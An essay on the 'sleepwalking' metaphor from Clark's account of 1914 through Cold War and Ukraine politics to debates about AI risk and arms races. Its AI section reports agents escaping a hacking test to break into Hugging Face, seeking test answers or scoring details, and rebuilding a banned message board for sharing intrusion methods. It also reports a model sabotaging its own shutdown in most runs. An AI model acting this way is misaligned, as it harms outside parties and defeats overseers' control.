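Many German readers nevertheless took Clark to mean that responsibility was equal. His book sold 160,000 copies in Germany within about four months. The journalist Cora Stephan wrote approvingly that it had "buried six-feet deep" the thesis of Germany's main responsibility. The historian Holger Afflerbach concluded that the Germans were guilty of causing the war, but no more than others were.

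In the January 2014 poll for the magazine *Stern*, only 9% of Germans blamed the other countries alone. Another 58% blamed every participating nation, but that figure is harder to interpret because someone who thought all the powers were to blame, but Germany most of all, could have chosen either that answer or the one that gave Germany the main responsibility. Mombauer sees a major shift in the poll, but she compares it with the earlier consensus among historians rather than with an earlier poll, so it is unclear how many people had changed their minds or whether Clark had persuaded them.

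Some of the enthusiasm was political. Herfried Münkler, whose own bestseller mainly blamed Russia, said that Germany could hardly pursue a responsible policy in Europe while believing that "we were guilty of everything". According to Oxford University Press, Geppert and Thomas Weber thought a false belief in war guilt had made German governments reluctant to lead or to defend the national interest. Krumeich and Röhl feared that playing down German responsibility would encourage a more assertive nationalism. The post calls Clark persuasive but suggests that both camps exaggerate the importance of 1914, since Europeans who talk about Germany's historical burden usually mean the Nazis.

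Critics charged that Clark's book had acquitted Germany. Wirsching (2014), in *Christopher Clark’s Sleepwalkers and the Germans. A misunderstanding?*, thinks many readers wanted to hear this, but Clark had not written it. He attributes the book's success to a lingering feeling among Germans that history and other Europeans had blamed them unjustly, a feeling the euro crisis had strengthened. He also criticises Clark for treating blame as a badly posed question, when people had been asking it since the invasion of Belgium. Clark did not acquit Germany, but he made it easy for readers to do so by refusing to say how responsibility was divided and by leaving out much of the German evidence.

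Clark's book caused outrage in Serbia. Serbs have traditionally seen the Serbia of 1914 as a small country wrongly accused by an empire, and many regard Princip as a national hero. Clark called the assassins "a squad of suicide bombers" and compared the murders with the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also wrote that it had become harder to see Serbia as a mere victim since the siege of Sarajevo and the massacre at Srebrenica in the 1990s. Those crimes may explain why historians became more willing to look at what the Serbian government of 1914 did, but they are not evidence about that government. In 2014 the authorities in the Serb-led part of Bosnia put up a statue of Princip in eastern Sarajevo.

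### The debate since the centenary

Mombauer's survey of the debate shows how far agreement has receded. She subtitled the 2002 edition *Controversies and Consensus*. The much expanded version, *The Causes of the First World War* (Mombauer, 2024), is subtitled *The Long Blame Game*. According to Nofi, in *Book Review*, most scholars in Mombauer's account now agree that Germany was not solely responsible, but they still disagree about how to divide the responsibility.

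Perry Anderson's *Disputing Disaster* (2024) studies six historians of the war's origins, including Renouvin, Albertini, Fischer and Clark. Hew Strachan, reviewing the book in *History Today*, explains that Anderson cares less about July 1914 than about the breakdown of the international system. After 1815 the great powers had prioritized peace among themselves, partly because they feared war would bring revolution. In Anderson's account, that order collapsed as Britain, France, Russia and later Italy fought for new overseas possessions, and the effects reached Europe through the Balkans.

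This gives the powers that fought Germany a larger part in the war's origins, but it doesn't change who took which risks in July. Introducing the 2017 debate, Robert Jervis wrote that Germany and Austria-Hungary may bear the primary responsibility for what happened in July 1914, while others bear a great deal for "how Europe got to that stage". He added that the reverse is also possible. In that case, Germany acted reasonably for a country surrounded by enemies, but it was surrounded because of its own earlier conduct.

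Strachan thinks that historians now lean towards shared responsibility, as they did in the early 1930s, while theorists of international relations remain "stubbornly wedded to the Fischer thesis". Mombauer, reviewing the same book in *Scholars in Arms*, asks how so many interpretations can survive when the archives have long offered abundant evidence. Trachtenberg answers that two historians can agree on every fact about 1914, and even on why each leader acted as he did, and still disagree about who was responsible. They would first have to agree on what a government may risk to protect itself or an ally.

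## How sleepwalking became a political warning

Writers used sleepwalking as an image of social failure long before Clark used it in the title of his book about 1914. The Austrian novelist Hermann Broch's trilogy *The Sleepwalkers* (1930–32) is set in Germany in 1888, 1903 and 1918, so it skips the outbreak of the war. The main characters are a Prussian officer who clings to the code of honour his uniform stands for, a bookkeeper who wants the world's accounts to balance, and an army deserter who swindles and murders his way to respectability. In an essay spread through the last novel, Broch blames a "disintegration of values", in which business, war and art each follow their own logic once no common belief connects them. The deserter is alert to his own interests, so Broch, like Clark, thought a shrewd person could be a sleepwalker. But Broch was describing a whole society over thirty years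 rather than a particular decision.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner applied the image to technology and called the problem "technological somnambulism". In *Technologies as Forms of Life*, Winner (1983) argued that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". He thought one cause was the belief that technologies are neutral tools. On this view, people pick up a tool, use it well or badly, and put it down again, so only the use seems to need judging. He thought another cause was technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own laws and society can only adapt. *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, records his objection that determinism ignores the genuine choices people make as technology develops.

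Winner also criticised the official practice of assessing a technology by its "impacts", because a list of good and bad effects can miss a change in how people live. He imagined one person walking down a street and another driving down it. The walker can stop at a shop window or talk to a passer-by, while the driver moves faster but is shut off from everyone outside. A study of accidents and exhaust fumes would not record that difference, although it changes what a street is for. The opening passage of The Jung Page's *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters*, an interview with Winner, gives the question he wanted people to ask instead: "what kind of world are we making?" His sleepwalkers may end up, without any crash, somewhere quite comfortable that nobody chose.

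### "Sleepwalking into" something

In Britain, "sleepwalking into" something bad became a stock phrase in public warnings. Statewatch's *Sleepwalking into a surveillance society?* reports one of the best-known examples. In August 2004 Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner, who enforced Britain's data protection law, told *The Times* he was worried that the country would "sleepwalk into a surveillance society". According to the legal news service Out-Law, he had three plans in mind: the government's plan for identity cards backed by a database, the statistics office's plan for a register of the whole population, and a bill before parliament that would create a database of every child.

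Thomas was warning about what the plans would add up to. He was not accusing anyone of acting unconsciously, since ministers had published their proposals. His warning is close to the reading of Clark in which nobody sees what separate choices will produce together. In November 2006, Statewatch recorded him saying that people were now "waking up to a surveillance society that is already all around us". The government had dropped the separate population register by then, but it continued with the other two schemes until 2010, when a new coalition cancelled the identity cards and switched off the children's database.

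The sleepwalking metaphor assumes that the danger is real and that the country is moving towards it. In September 2005 Trevor Phillips, the head of Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, said the country was "sleepwalking" to segregation. Nissa Finney and Ludi Simpson replied in *Sleepwalking to Segregation?* (2009) that census figures showed ethnic groups becoming more mixed across neighbourhoods. If they were right, Britain wasn't heading where Phillips said it was. Listeners can easily miss a mistaken forecast like this because the word "sleepwalking" draws their attention to whether people are aware of the danger.

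### Clark's title in Berlin

Clark's book gave this loose idiom a historical example just before the centenary of 1914 and Russia's seizure of Crimea. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, read it early in 2014 and, according to The Guardian (2022), urged her ministers to read it too. Her foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, cited it at the Munich Security Conference that February. The journalist Berthold Kohler called it "a kind of anti-script for the Crimean Crisis", meaning that Western diplomats were using it as a guide to what to avoid.

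Kohler's remark appears in the University of Cambridge's submission to a 2021 research assessment, which lists the book's political uses. The assessment rewards influence, so the university had an interest in making the book's influence look large. But the university concedes that it would be "absurd" to suggest that the book had prevented a war. It claims only that people used the book as "an argument for extreme caution" and for avoiding provocation. In December 2017, for example, the UN envoy Jeffrey Feltman gave a copy to North Korea's foreign minister to show how escalation can lead to a war that neither side wants.

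The former chancellor Helmut Schmidt drew the parallel with Ukraine in a 2014 article for *Die Zeit* called "Us sleepwalkers". He had made a similar comparison in the newspaper *Bild* that May. The Local's *Ex-German chancellor Helmut Schmidt slams EU over Ukraine* (2014) reports that he also accused the European Commission of attempting "to annex Ukraine". Schmidt thus put much of the blame for the danger on his own side. The Local's article describes Clark's book as a study of "how clueless" the leaders of 1914 were about the carnage to come. Many politicians probably met Clark's argument in summaries like this one, which leave out how calculating the leaders were.

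Olaf Scholz was chancellor when Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He told foreign journalists off the record that Clark's book showed how irresponsible politicians could goad one another into a war in nobody's interest. In April *Der Spiegel* reported that he had told a private government meeting, "I am not Kaiser Wilhelm". The New Statesman's *Shadows of the First World War loom over Germany's ambiguous response* (2022) explains that he meant he would not let Germany slide into a major European war. The commentator Christoph Schwennicke warned that sending heavy weapons to Kyiv could become "the Sarajevo incident of a Third World War".

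### Clark's objection

Clark told the Guardian that the analogy with 1914 was "so flawed", because one power had plainly broken the peace in Ukraine, in 2014 and again in 2022. Europe was no longer divided into two alliance systems, and there was no chain of governments each waiting to see what the next would do. In DW's *From WWI to Russia's war* (2022), he said that Russia's troop build-up had at first reminded him of 1914, because he thought Vladimir Putin might be using it to extract concessions and would then withdraw the troops. Such a bluff would have resembled the gambles of July 1914. But it turned out that Putin had been "planning a war all along".

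His own advice had also changed. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, he told Kemp and Meduna that caution and restraint were needed to avoid further escalation. In 2022 he still defended Scholz's reluctance, saying that people would be appalled by a German chancellor who was eager for a fight. But he thought Germany was losing credibility and needed to follow its quiet words with "concerted action". He complained that sleepwalking had become "a cipher for saying let's not do anything precipitous or risky at all".

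The objection is convincing about Ukraine but less so about 1914. Clark told DW that in 1914 "there is no single actor who just decides to invade another territory". But Austria-Hungary decided to attack Serbia and wrote an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to refuse. Historians such as Röhl, who think Berlin and Vienna conspired to start the war, would find the two cases more alike than Clark does. If a few men in two capitals took a deliberate gamble in 1914, the other powers needed to deter them early, and 1914 gives no support to the argument for holding back weapons from Ukraine. Scholz's lesson therefore depends on accepting Clark's account of the war.

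The book's influence on German policy is also doubtful. Clark himself suggested that people already feared escalation and so looked for an event that "brings home the dangers of precipitous action". The New Statesman gives other reasons why Germans invoked 1914. Many treat the Nazi crimes as beyond comparison, which makes the 1930s awkward to use in an argument, and the country's exporters had profited from the global order that seemed to be breaking up. Scholz's government did agree to send heavy weapons, though slowly.

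### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

John F. Kennedy is the usual example of a leader whom a book about 1914 changed. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave him Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* in 1962, a few months before American spy planes found Soviet missile sites in Cuba. According to *The Dramatist* (2012), a profile of Tuchman in *Humanities*, Kennedy learned from the book that a leader should leave both himself and his opponent options, and should not let military timetables overtake diplomacy. On 26 October, at the height of the crisis, he told his brother Robert and two aides that he would give nobody cause to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. The crisis ended with a bargain in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States later removed its own from Turkey.

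History News Network's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War* makes the strongest claim for Tuchman, that probably no other popular history has informed a president's actions in a crisis so much. Its best evidence is a July 1962 letter in which Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that misunderstanding and "mutual irritation" had often played a part in starting wars. Kennedy wrote it three months before the crisis, so he can't have made this up afterwards to explain his success.

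The remark about *The Missiles of October* is weaker evidence. It comes from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, and *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of Robert's role to the same book. Even if the president made the remark, he had already chosen a naval blockade over an immediate air strike and announced it four days earlier. Library of America's *How Barbara Tuchman's The Guns of August influenced decision making* (2012) asks whether a president who had not read Tuchman would have acted differently, which nobody can answer with confidence. His advisers also argued from Pearl Harbor, Suez and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, and General Curtis LeMay, who wanted to bomb the missile sites, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy had several historical analogies to choose from and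 picked the one that supported caution, much as Clark thinks the Germans did in 2022.

The historian Sheldon Stern, the first scholar to evaluate the tapes of the White House meetings, had expected to hear a relentless Cold Warrior. He wrote for History News Network that once the crisis came, Kennedy used his political skill to avert a nuclear war. But Stern also concludes that Kennedy's administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis, Schwarz (2013) reports in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy had approved plans to undermine the Cuban government, and they continued after he read Tuchman. Her book covers the diplomacy of July 1914 in about a paragraph and opens its account of the crisis on 1 August, with the armies about to move. A reader could learn from it how to handle a crisis that had already started, but very little about his own part in causing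 one.

Tuchman's history also popularised the idea that people in 1914 expected a short war, which most specialists have since abandoned. Her advice was still good in October 1962, because both leaders wanted to avoid a war, each could offer the other something, and giving the adversary room to move required little sacrifice. An accurate account of 1914 is therefore neither necessary for good advice nor enough to guarantee it, since the new case may be different.

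### Experiments on metaphor

Psychologists have tried to measure whether a metaphor alone can change what people want done. In the best-known study, *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short paragraph about rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. Some read that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus", followed by identical statistics. In a version where only that word differed, 71% of the "beast" group wanted more enforcement, such as extra police, compared with 54% of the "virus" group, who were more likely to favour social reform. Most participants said the statistics had influenced them, and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

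The result did not hold up well when others tried to replicate it. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments with the same story and added a version without a metaphor. They found no difference between the groups. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever word the text used. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that the materials needed updating because public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. With new materials, they found an effect again.

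Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled earlier experiments in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) and found that metaphorical messages were, on average, slightly more persuasive than literal ones. The correlation was about 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 17-point gap in the Addison study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, assuming groups of equal size. This comparison is rough because the Addison study tested one metaphor against another rather than against literal language.

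A warning metaphor may affect how urgent a problem feels more than which policy people choose. In a 2017 survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Thibodeau described the response to climate change as either a "war" or a "race". People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and said they were more willing to save energy. But participants in these experiments answered questions about a paragraph they had just read, while a chancellor hears arguments for months from advisers with rival metaphors and has much more to lose. The experiments give little reason to think the word "sleepwalking" could have decided German policy, though it may have made caution feel more pressing to people who already favoured it.

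### Wake up or hold back

Calling people sleepwalkers implies that they should wake up, but not what they should do next, and speakers have used the word to recommend opposite things. In *West must wake up to Putin danger*, Ian Birrell asks whether Western societies will go on "sleepwalking into disaster", and he wants them to confront Russia. Edward Lucas, in CEPA's *History Matters*, likewise accuses those who were slow to confront Russia of sleepwalking. Cohen, in *The misuse of history*, admires Clark's book but says German politicians used it to justify "appeasing Vladimir Putin". In April 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the European Parliament that he did not want to belong to a generation of sleepwalkers, and asked it for more ambitious action.

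The Greek politician Alexis Tsipras used the book against Merkel. In *Le Monde* in January 2014, when he led the opposition to the austerity that Greece's creditors demanded, he wrote that leaders who habitually threaten extreme outcomes may bring them about. This was a fair use of Clark, who describes how leaders helped to cause the war by preparing for the worst. The argument also suited Tsipras, who wanted the creditors to stop threatening Greece.

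Holding back is good advice when each side is reacting to the other and both would rather stop, but it can be bad advice when one side has already decided to attack, because restraint may make the attack easier. Clark told DW that letting Putin do as he liked would legitimise a crime, while overreacting could make the war bigger, so the West had to "dose its responses carefully". No metaphor can determine how strong those responses should be. Attree (2022), in *Russia's mobilisation and the ghosts of 1914*, still recommended Clark's book that November to anyone "grappling with the Ukraine crisis", and warned against people who glibly play down the risk of escalation. He had a point even if the analogy was poor, because a nuclear power can escalate a war that it alone began.

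In 2022 Clark told the Guardian that there was no longer any risk of sleepwalking, since Putin had woken everyone up. German politicians still argued for the next two years about which weapons to send to Ukraine. The comparison with 1914 remains in use. In November 2026 the historian Odd Arne Westad discussed the parallels between the years before 1914 and today's increasingly multipolar world on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Is 2026 the New 1914?* (2026).

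## What people mean by sleepwalking into an AI catastrophe

In *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, a January 2025 book review for The Spectator, the former American diplomat Mitchell Reiss asked whether the months before August 1914 and the years before September 1939 had felt like the present. He then asked, "Are we sleepwalking towards disaster?" He was reviewing *Genesis*, which the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote at the end of his life with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

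Reiss doesn't say who "we" are, but the people he describes seem aware of what they are doing, and his account implies that greater awareness would achieve little. AI companies put speed and secrecy ahead of safety because so much money and power is at stake. Governments race because they fear that coming second could mean "perpetual servitude". They lack any agreement about which risks are unacceptable. The book suggests an international body that would license AI production facilities, or a joint protocol between the United States and China. Reiss doubts that either would work, since the two countries are rivals in almost everything and other states would not accept a subordinate position permanently. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents did agree that a human must always remain in the nuclear chain of command, but he thinks this falls far short of what is needed.

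The comparison with 1914 conveys a mood more than an argument. Reiss feels that people are "in the grip of forces largely beyond our control", the impression Clark called an optical illusion. His two dates also suggest different policies. The usual lesson of 1939 is that other governments should have confronted Hitler sooner, while politicians who cite Clark usually want restraint. An American president who accepted both lessons would not know whether to speed up the race with China or slow it down.

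The newsletter writer Olivier Gomez uses the word as a plain idiom in *AI's Three Dark Paths*, warning that AI could break society from the inside "while we cheer it on" and that "we're sleepwalking straight into it". Other people make similar complaints without using the word. Some worry about inattentive lawmakers and voters, and some about companies that lose control of their own systems. Others fear that society will slowly come to depend on AI, or that rival states will drift into an arms race or a war.

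### Lawmakers and voters

US senator Bernie Sanders writes in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that AI gets "far too little discussion" in Congress, in the media and among the public. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders, after meeting technology leaders in California, said Congress and the American people had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) compared lawmakers in London to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up until it is too late. The frog is a better image than the sleepwalker for a parliament that watches companies build AI, because the frog sits still while someone else turns up the heat. The sleepwalker better describes the companies, since a sleepwalker gets into danger by moving.

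Leaders can also be awake to a technology's benefits but not to its risks. The AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe began *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) by observing that world leaders had "woken up to the potential" of AI. Governments had announced billions of dollars of funding and nearly twenty national plans. Five years later, the University of Oxford announced a paper in *Science* with a press release titled *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The paper's authors included the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

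Britain offers good evidence for the charge of inattention. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the official record, *Superintelligent AI* (Clement-Jones, 2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones recalled that eight years earlier a Lords committee had recommended that Britain handle AI as the Warnock committee had handled embryo research, with an expert inquiry to prepare the law. Nobody had followed the advice. He also said that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill. The blogger lovkush, who collected the main speeches in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, found that the minister never directly mentioned superintelligence in her reply and mostly described how much Britain was investing in AI.

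But the same debate shows that many legislators had noticed the danger. It was the Lords' second debate on the subject within a month, and the speakers mainly disagreed about what would work. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international rules "our only hope". Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and wanted the government to consider legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing, which was still voluntary. Pauline Neville-Jones said that the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and would probably obstruct others who tried.

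Inattention explains even less in Washington. The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the US government has taken "a conscious decision not to regulate AI". In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate it. In May Trump postponed an order on the voluntary review of new models, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that. Postponing the order may have been a bad decision, but he gave a reason for it. The weaker version he signed on 2 June asked some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. The public wasn't oblivious either. Ferguson cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI was developing and 76% thought it needed regulation.

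### Companies that lose control

In the summer of 2026, the frontier developer OpenAI failed to notice what its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing. It was testing how well they could hack and had relaxed their usual refusals for the test. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a summary by the campaign group ControlAI, which the journalist Claire Berlinski quotes in her account of the incident in *The Thought*, OpenAI did not know this was happening, and the two companies took days to trace the attack to an AI. According to the summary, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how it was scored.

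"Sleepwalking", in the sense of unawareness, fairly describes those few days but fits the preceding weeks less well. OpenAI was running the test because it knew its agents might be dangerous hackers. It had already found and shut down an unauthorised message board where agents swapped ways of breaking into systems, and within two days the agents had built another. Berlinski calls the companies "reckless beyond belief", which usually implies some awareness of the risk.

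ControlAI made a related accusation in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026). OpenAI had just said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that the company had dismantled the team that assessed such thresholds. Unless OpenAI gave that work to someone else, it might know less about its next model than about its last one.

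People who fear a loss of control disagree about what waking up would involve. ControlAI wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence. OpenAI responded to the attack by announcing a two-week pause in training its frontier models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gives the warning himself. Gomez's newsletter covers three "scary categories" of AI danger that Altman described, including loss of control, and quotes his complaint that the world is not taking the companies seriously.

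### Gradual dependence

In *The AI Bargain*, Erhardt Graeff (2026) predicts that AI will be "just good enough that we won't give it up". He expects it to shape far more of people's decisions over the next decade, although most people will not have asked for that. *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), by a university teacher in EDUCAUSE Review, describes how this can happen. Students began by asking AI to draft emails and summarise articles, which saved time and helped them think. Over three years, many came to depend on it, so gradually that they did not notice. The forum post *The Adolescence is Already Here* calls this "voluntary dependence" and argues that today's AI is already powerful enough to cause it. Each success makes people trust the system a little more, and they carry that trust over to other tasks.

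This use of the metaphor is the closest to Langdon Winner's and in some ways the most apt. Each step is sensible, none looks like a crisis, and people may lose the judgement they would need to notice what is happening. The students apparently did not know what they were handing over, but some people do. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, who want the United States to win the AI race, state at the end of *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote their section on the state of AI, after one of them had worked out its ideas and structure in conversation with the model.

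Students who can't write an essay unaided are not a catastrophe on the scale of a great war. Ferguson also discusses a much worse possibility, using the historian Matthew Lowenstein's comparison with horses. Horses did well in industrial society for a long time, and their number in Britain rose from 1.3 million to about 3.3 million in the century to 1911. Engines then made them unnecessary, and by 1965 only 21,000 still worked on British farms. Lowenstein argues that a dependent creature can flourish until the stronger one stops needing it. If that is the danger, people could become more comfortable without being any safer. This argument has little to do with 1914, when a few dozen men made identifiable decisions over five weeks.

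### Rival states

Comparisons with 1914 fit best for the rivalry between the United States and China. Kissinger drew this comparison in an interview with The Economist in May 2023. According to a summary by Re: Russia (2023), he said that, as before the First World War, neither country had much room for political concessions and any imbalance could lead to disaster. He added that military AI made the situation worse and left the two countries only five to ten years to find a way of getting along. According to Fortune (2023), he thought each had convinced itself that the other was a strategic danger.

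Kissinger was describing leaders who see a danger but have few ways to back down, not leaders who are unaware of it. His version makes today's danger seem greater, but Clark would question the history, because he thinks the statesmen of 1914 had options until quite late.

Berlinski considers today's rivalries far more dangerous than those of 1914, because all the participants have nuclear weapons. She calls the current wars "warm-up wars", like the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. She concedes that nuclear weapons change the incentives profoundly, so the comparison could equally suggest that leaders will be more careful than they were in 1914. Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns of repeating the twentieth century's "darker chapters" at "digital speed", but doesn't say which ones.

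Other writers describe a similar danger without mentioning 1914. In *Speech on the Book Launch of David Howell’s The Coming Anarchy* (2025), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky said that no government will limit a harmful technology if doing so gives a potential enemy an advantage. He wanted governments to ask how much of a threat China and Russia pose before joining an arms race. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026), Capri says that faulty or compromised AI could itself set off a world war. He sees Washington and Beijing putting their own interests ahead of safety, so he wants middle-sized powers such as Britain, Japan and Canada to build safety institutions, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. He also wants them to keep trying to involve the two rivals, whose actions will affect the risks most.

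Ferguson, who has written a well-known history of the First World War, compares the present with other periods. He sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The companies remind him of the Mafia families of the 1950s, and the race between the superpowers reminds him of the years before the Cuban Missile Crisis. He likens America's lead in AI to its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

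Even so, one of Ferguson's arguments would have been familiar in Berlin in 1914. He thinks that the longer China waits, the more it risks an American cyberattack that it could not withstand. It might therefore act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where factories make nearly all the world's most advanced chips. This logic of preventive war could appeal to a Chinese leader who fully understood the dangers. Ferguson wants the United States to show restraint and the two governments to agree to stop the most powerful models from spreading.

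Dodge and Hochberg think that such an agreement would be a disaster. They argue that the United States and China are racing because they want different world orders, and that no treaty can remove that disagreement. In their view, an American government would obey the rules while China cheated, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see what a model is for, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They conclude that the United States should deny its rivals chips, software and talent, and go "as quickly as possible".

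Both papers start from the fact that China is behind in AI. Ferguson concludes that China has a strong reason to negotiate, because it is vulnerable. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it would use negotiations to slow the leader down while it caught up. Both motives could be real at once, in which case the question is whether anyone can verify an agreement, and Dodge and Hochberg have a serious point about that. But they also report an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow one. They take this as a reason to stop powerful models from spreading, but it is just as much a reason to worry about the country that builds them first, and going faster does not reduce that risk.

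### Structural risk

The idea that competition can itself be a source of danger entered AI policy with an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. In 2019 analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, when someone uses it to do harm, and accidents, when a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, which is danger that comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one machine's failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* credits their essay with introducing the term.

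AI can change the situation in which governments act, and existing competition can make AI more dangerous. For example, AI might help one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate, even if it wanted only to defend itself and every AI system worked as intended. Competition may have played a part in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jerky ride would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

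Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their first example from 1914. They write that, on a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. They acknowledge that historians still dispute this interpretation. Timetables help explain the last days of July, but they had no part in the blank cheque, which Germany issued more than three weeks before the general mobilisations began. The example is also weaker if Germany's leaders took a calculated risk, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the view that the war came largely from "defensive decisions and uncertainty".

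Some writers compare structural risk to an avalanche. Asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving, because in many situations a change in one actor's behaviour would not change the danger much.

An invented example shows how two well-informed states can get stuck. Each can race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing it 0, and an AI catastrophe −1. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Racing is then worth

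0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.05.

If one state holds back and the other races alone, the chance of catastrophe falls to 20%, but the cautious state loses the race if there is no catastrophe. The state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The state that holds back has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too.

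Whether the two sides could keep an agreement depends on how much mutual restraint is worth to them. If it is worth 0.5, each would rather break the agreement and take the 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Capri uses for military AI. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But if mutual restraint is worth 0.7, each side would keep the agreement as long as it was sure the other would too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to see the race this way. According to a speaker in the Lords, he said in January 2026 that he would support a halt if every other country and company agreed to it.

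The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, probably resembles the second case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite it as a hopeful precedent, and so did Clement-Jones in the Lords. But governments did not expect to gain global dominance from making more refrigerant gas, so they were less tempted to cheat than they would be with AI.

States may accept very high risks before they stop. With these numbers, each would keep racing against a racing rival until the chance of catastrophe reached about 47%. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this kind of situation a "suicide region", where states race despite a likely catastrophe because they regard certain defeat as worse. A state that thinks defeat is just as bad as catastrophe will race at any risk below 100%, since holding back guarantees one or the other.

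Structural risk resembles the reading of Clark in which each leader's choice made sense to that leader but none saw what the choices would produce together. In both, the harm comes from a combination of decisions, so looking for one guilty party will miss much of the explanation. But Clark's leaders didn't see how their decisions would combine, while the two states in the example know every number and race anyway. Explaining the interaction might stop actors who don't see it, but those who already understand it need a reason to trust the others or a way to make them stop too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend shared norms and institutions, and they wanted governments to start work on them in 2019, at "a time of relative calm and stability".

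The AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected to the word "structural" on grounds that Clark's critics would recognise. Commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he wrote that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He thought "accident" carried more blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example shows that a structural explanation doesn't have to excuse anyone. Uber's engineers were under pressure from competitors and their chief executive, and they still chose to switch off the brake.

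## Whether AI developers and governments are blind to the danger

Historians know what Bethmann Hollweg feared in July 1914 mainly from notes that his adviser later reworked. AI developers, by contrast, have published their fears under their own names and before any catastrophe, so hindsight can't have influenced their statements. Anyone who wants to call them sleepwalkers has to start from those statements.

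### What insiders have said

Warnings about AI began years before the present alarm. Lennard (2026) recalls in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that in 2023 the heads of the major AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a 38-page essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to *Anthropic's warning to the world* in Axios, he feared that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. He wrote that "humanity needs to wake up" and that he was trying "to jolt people awake". He also expected the leaders of AI companies to be tempted to play down the risks, because there was so much money to be made.

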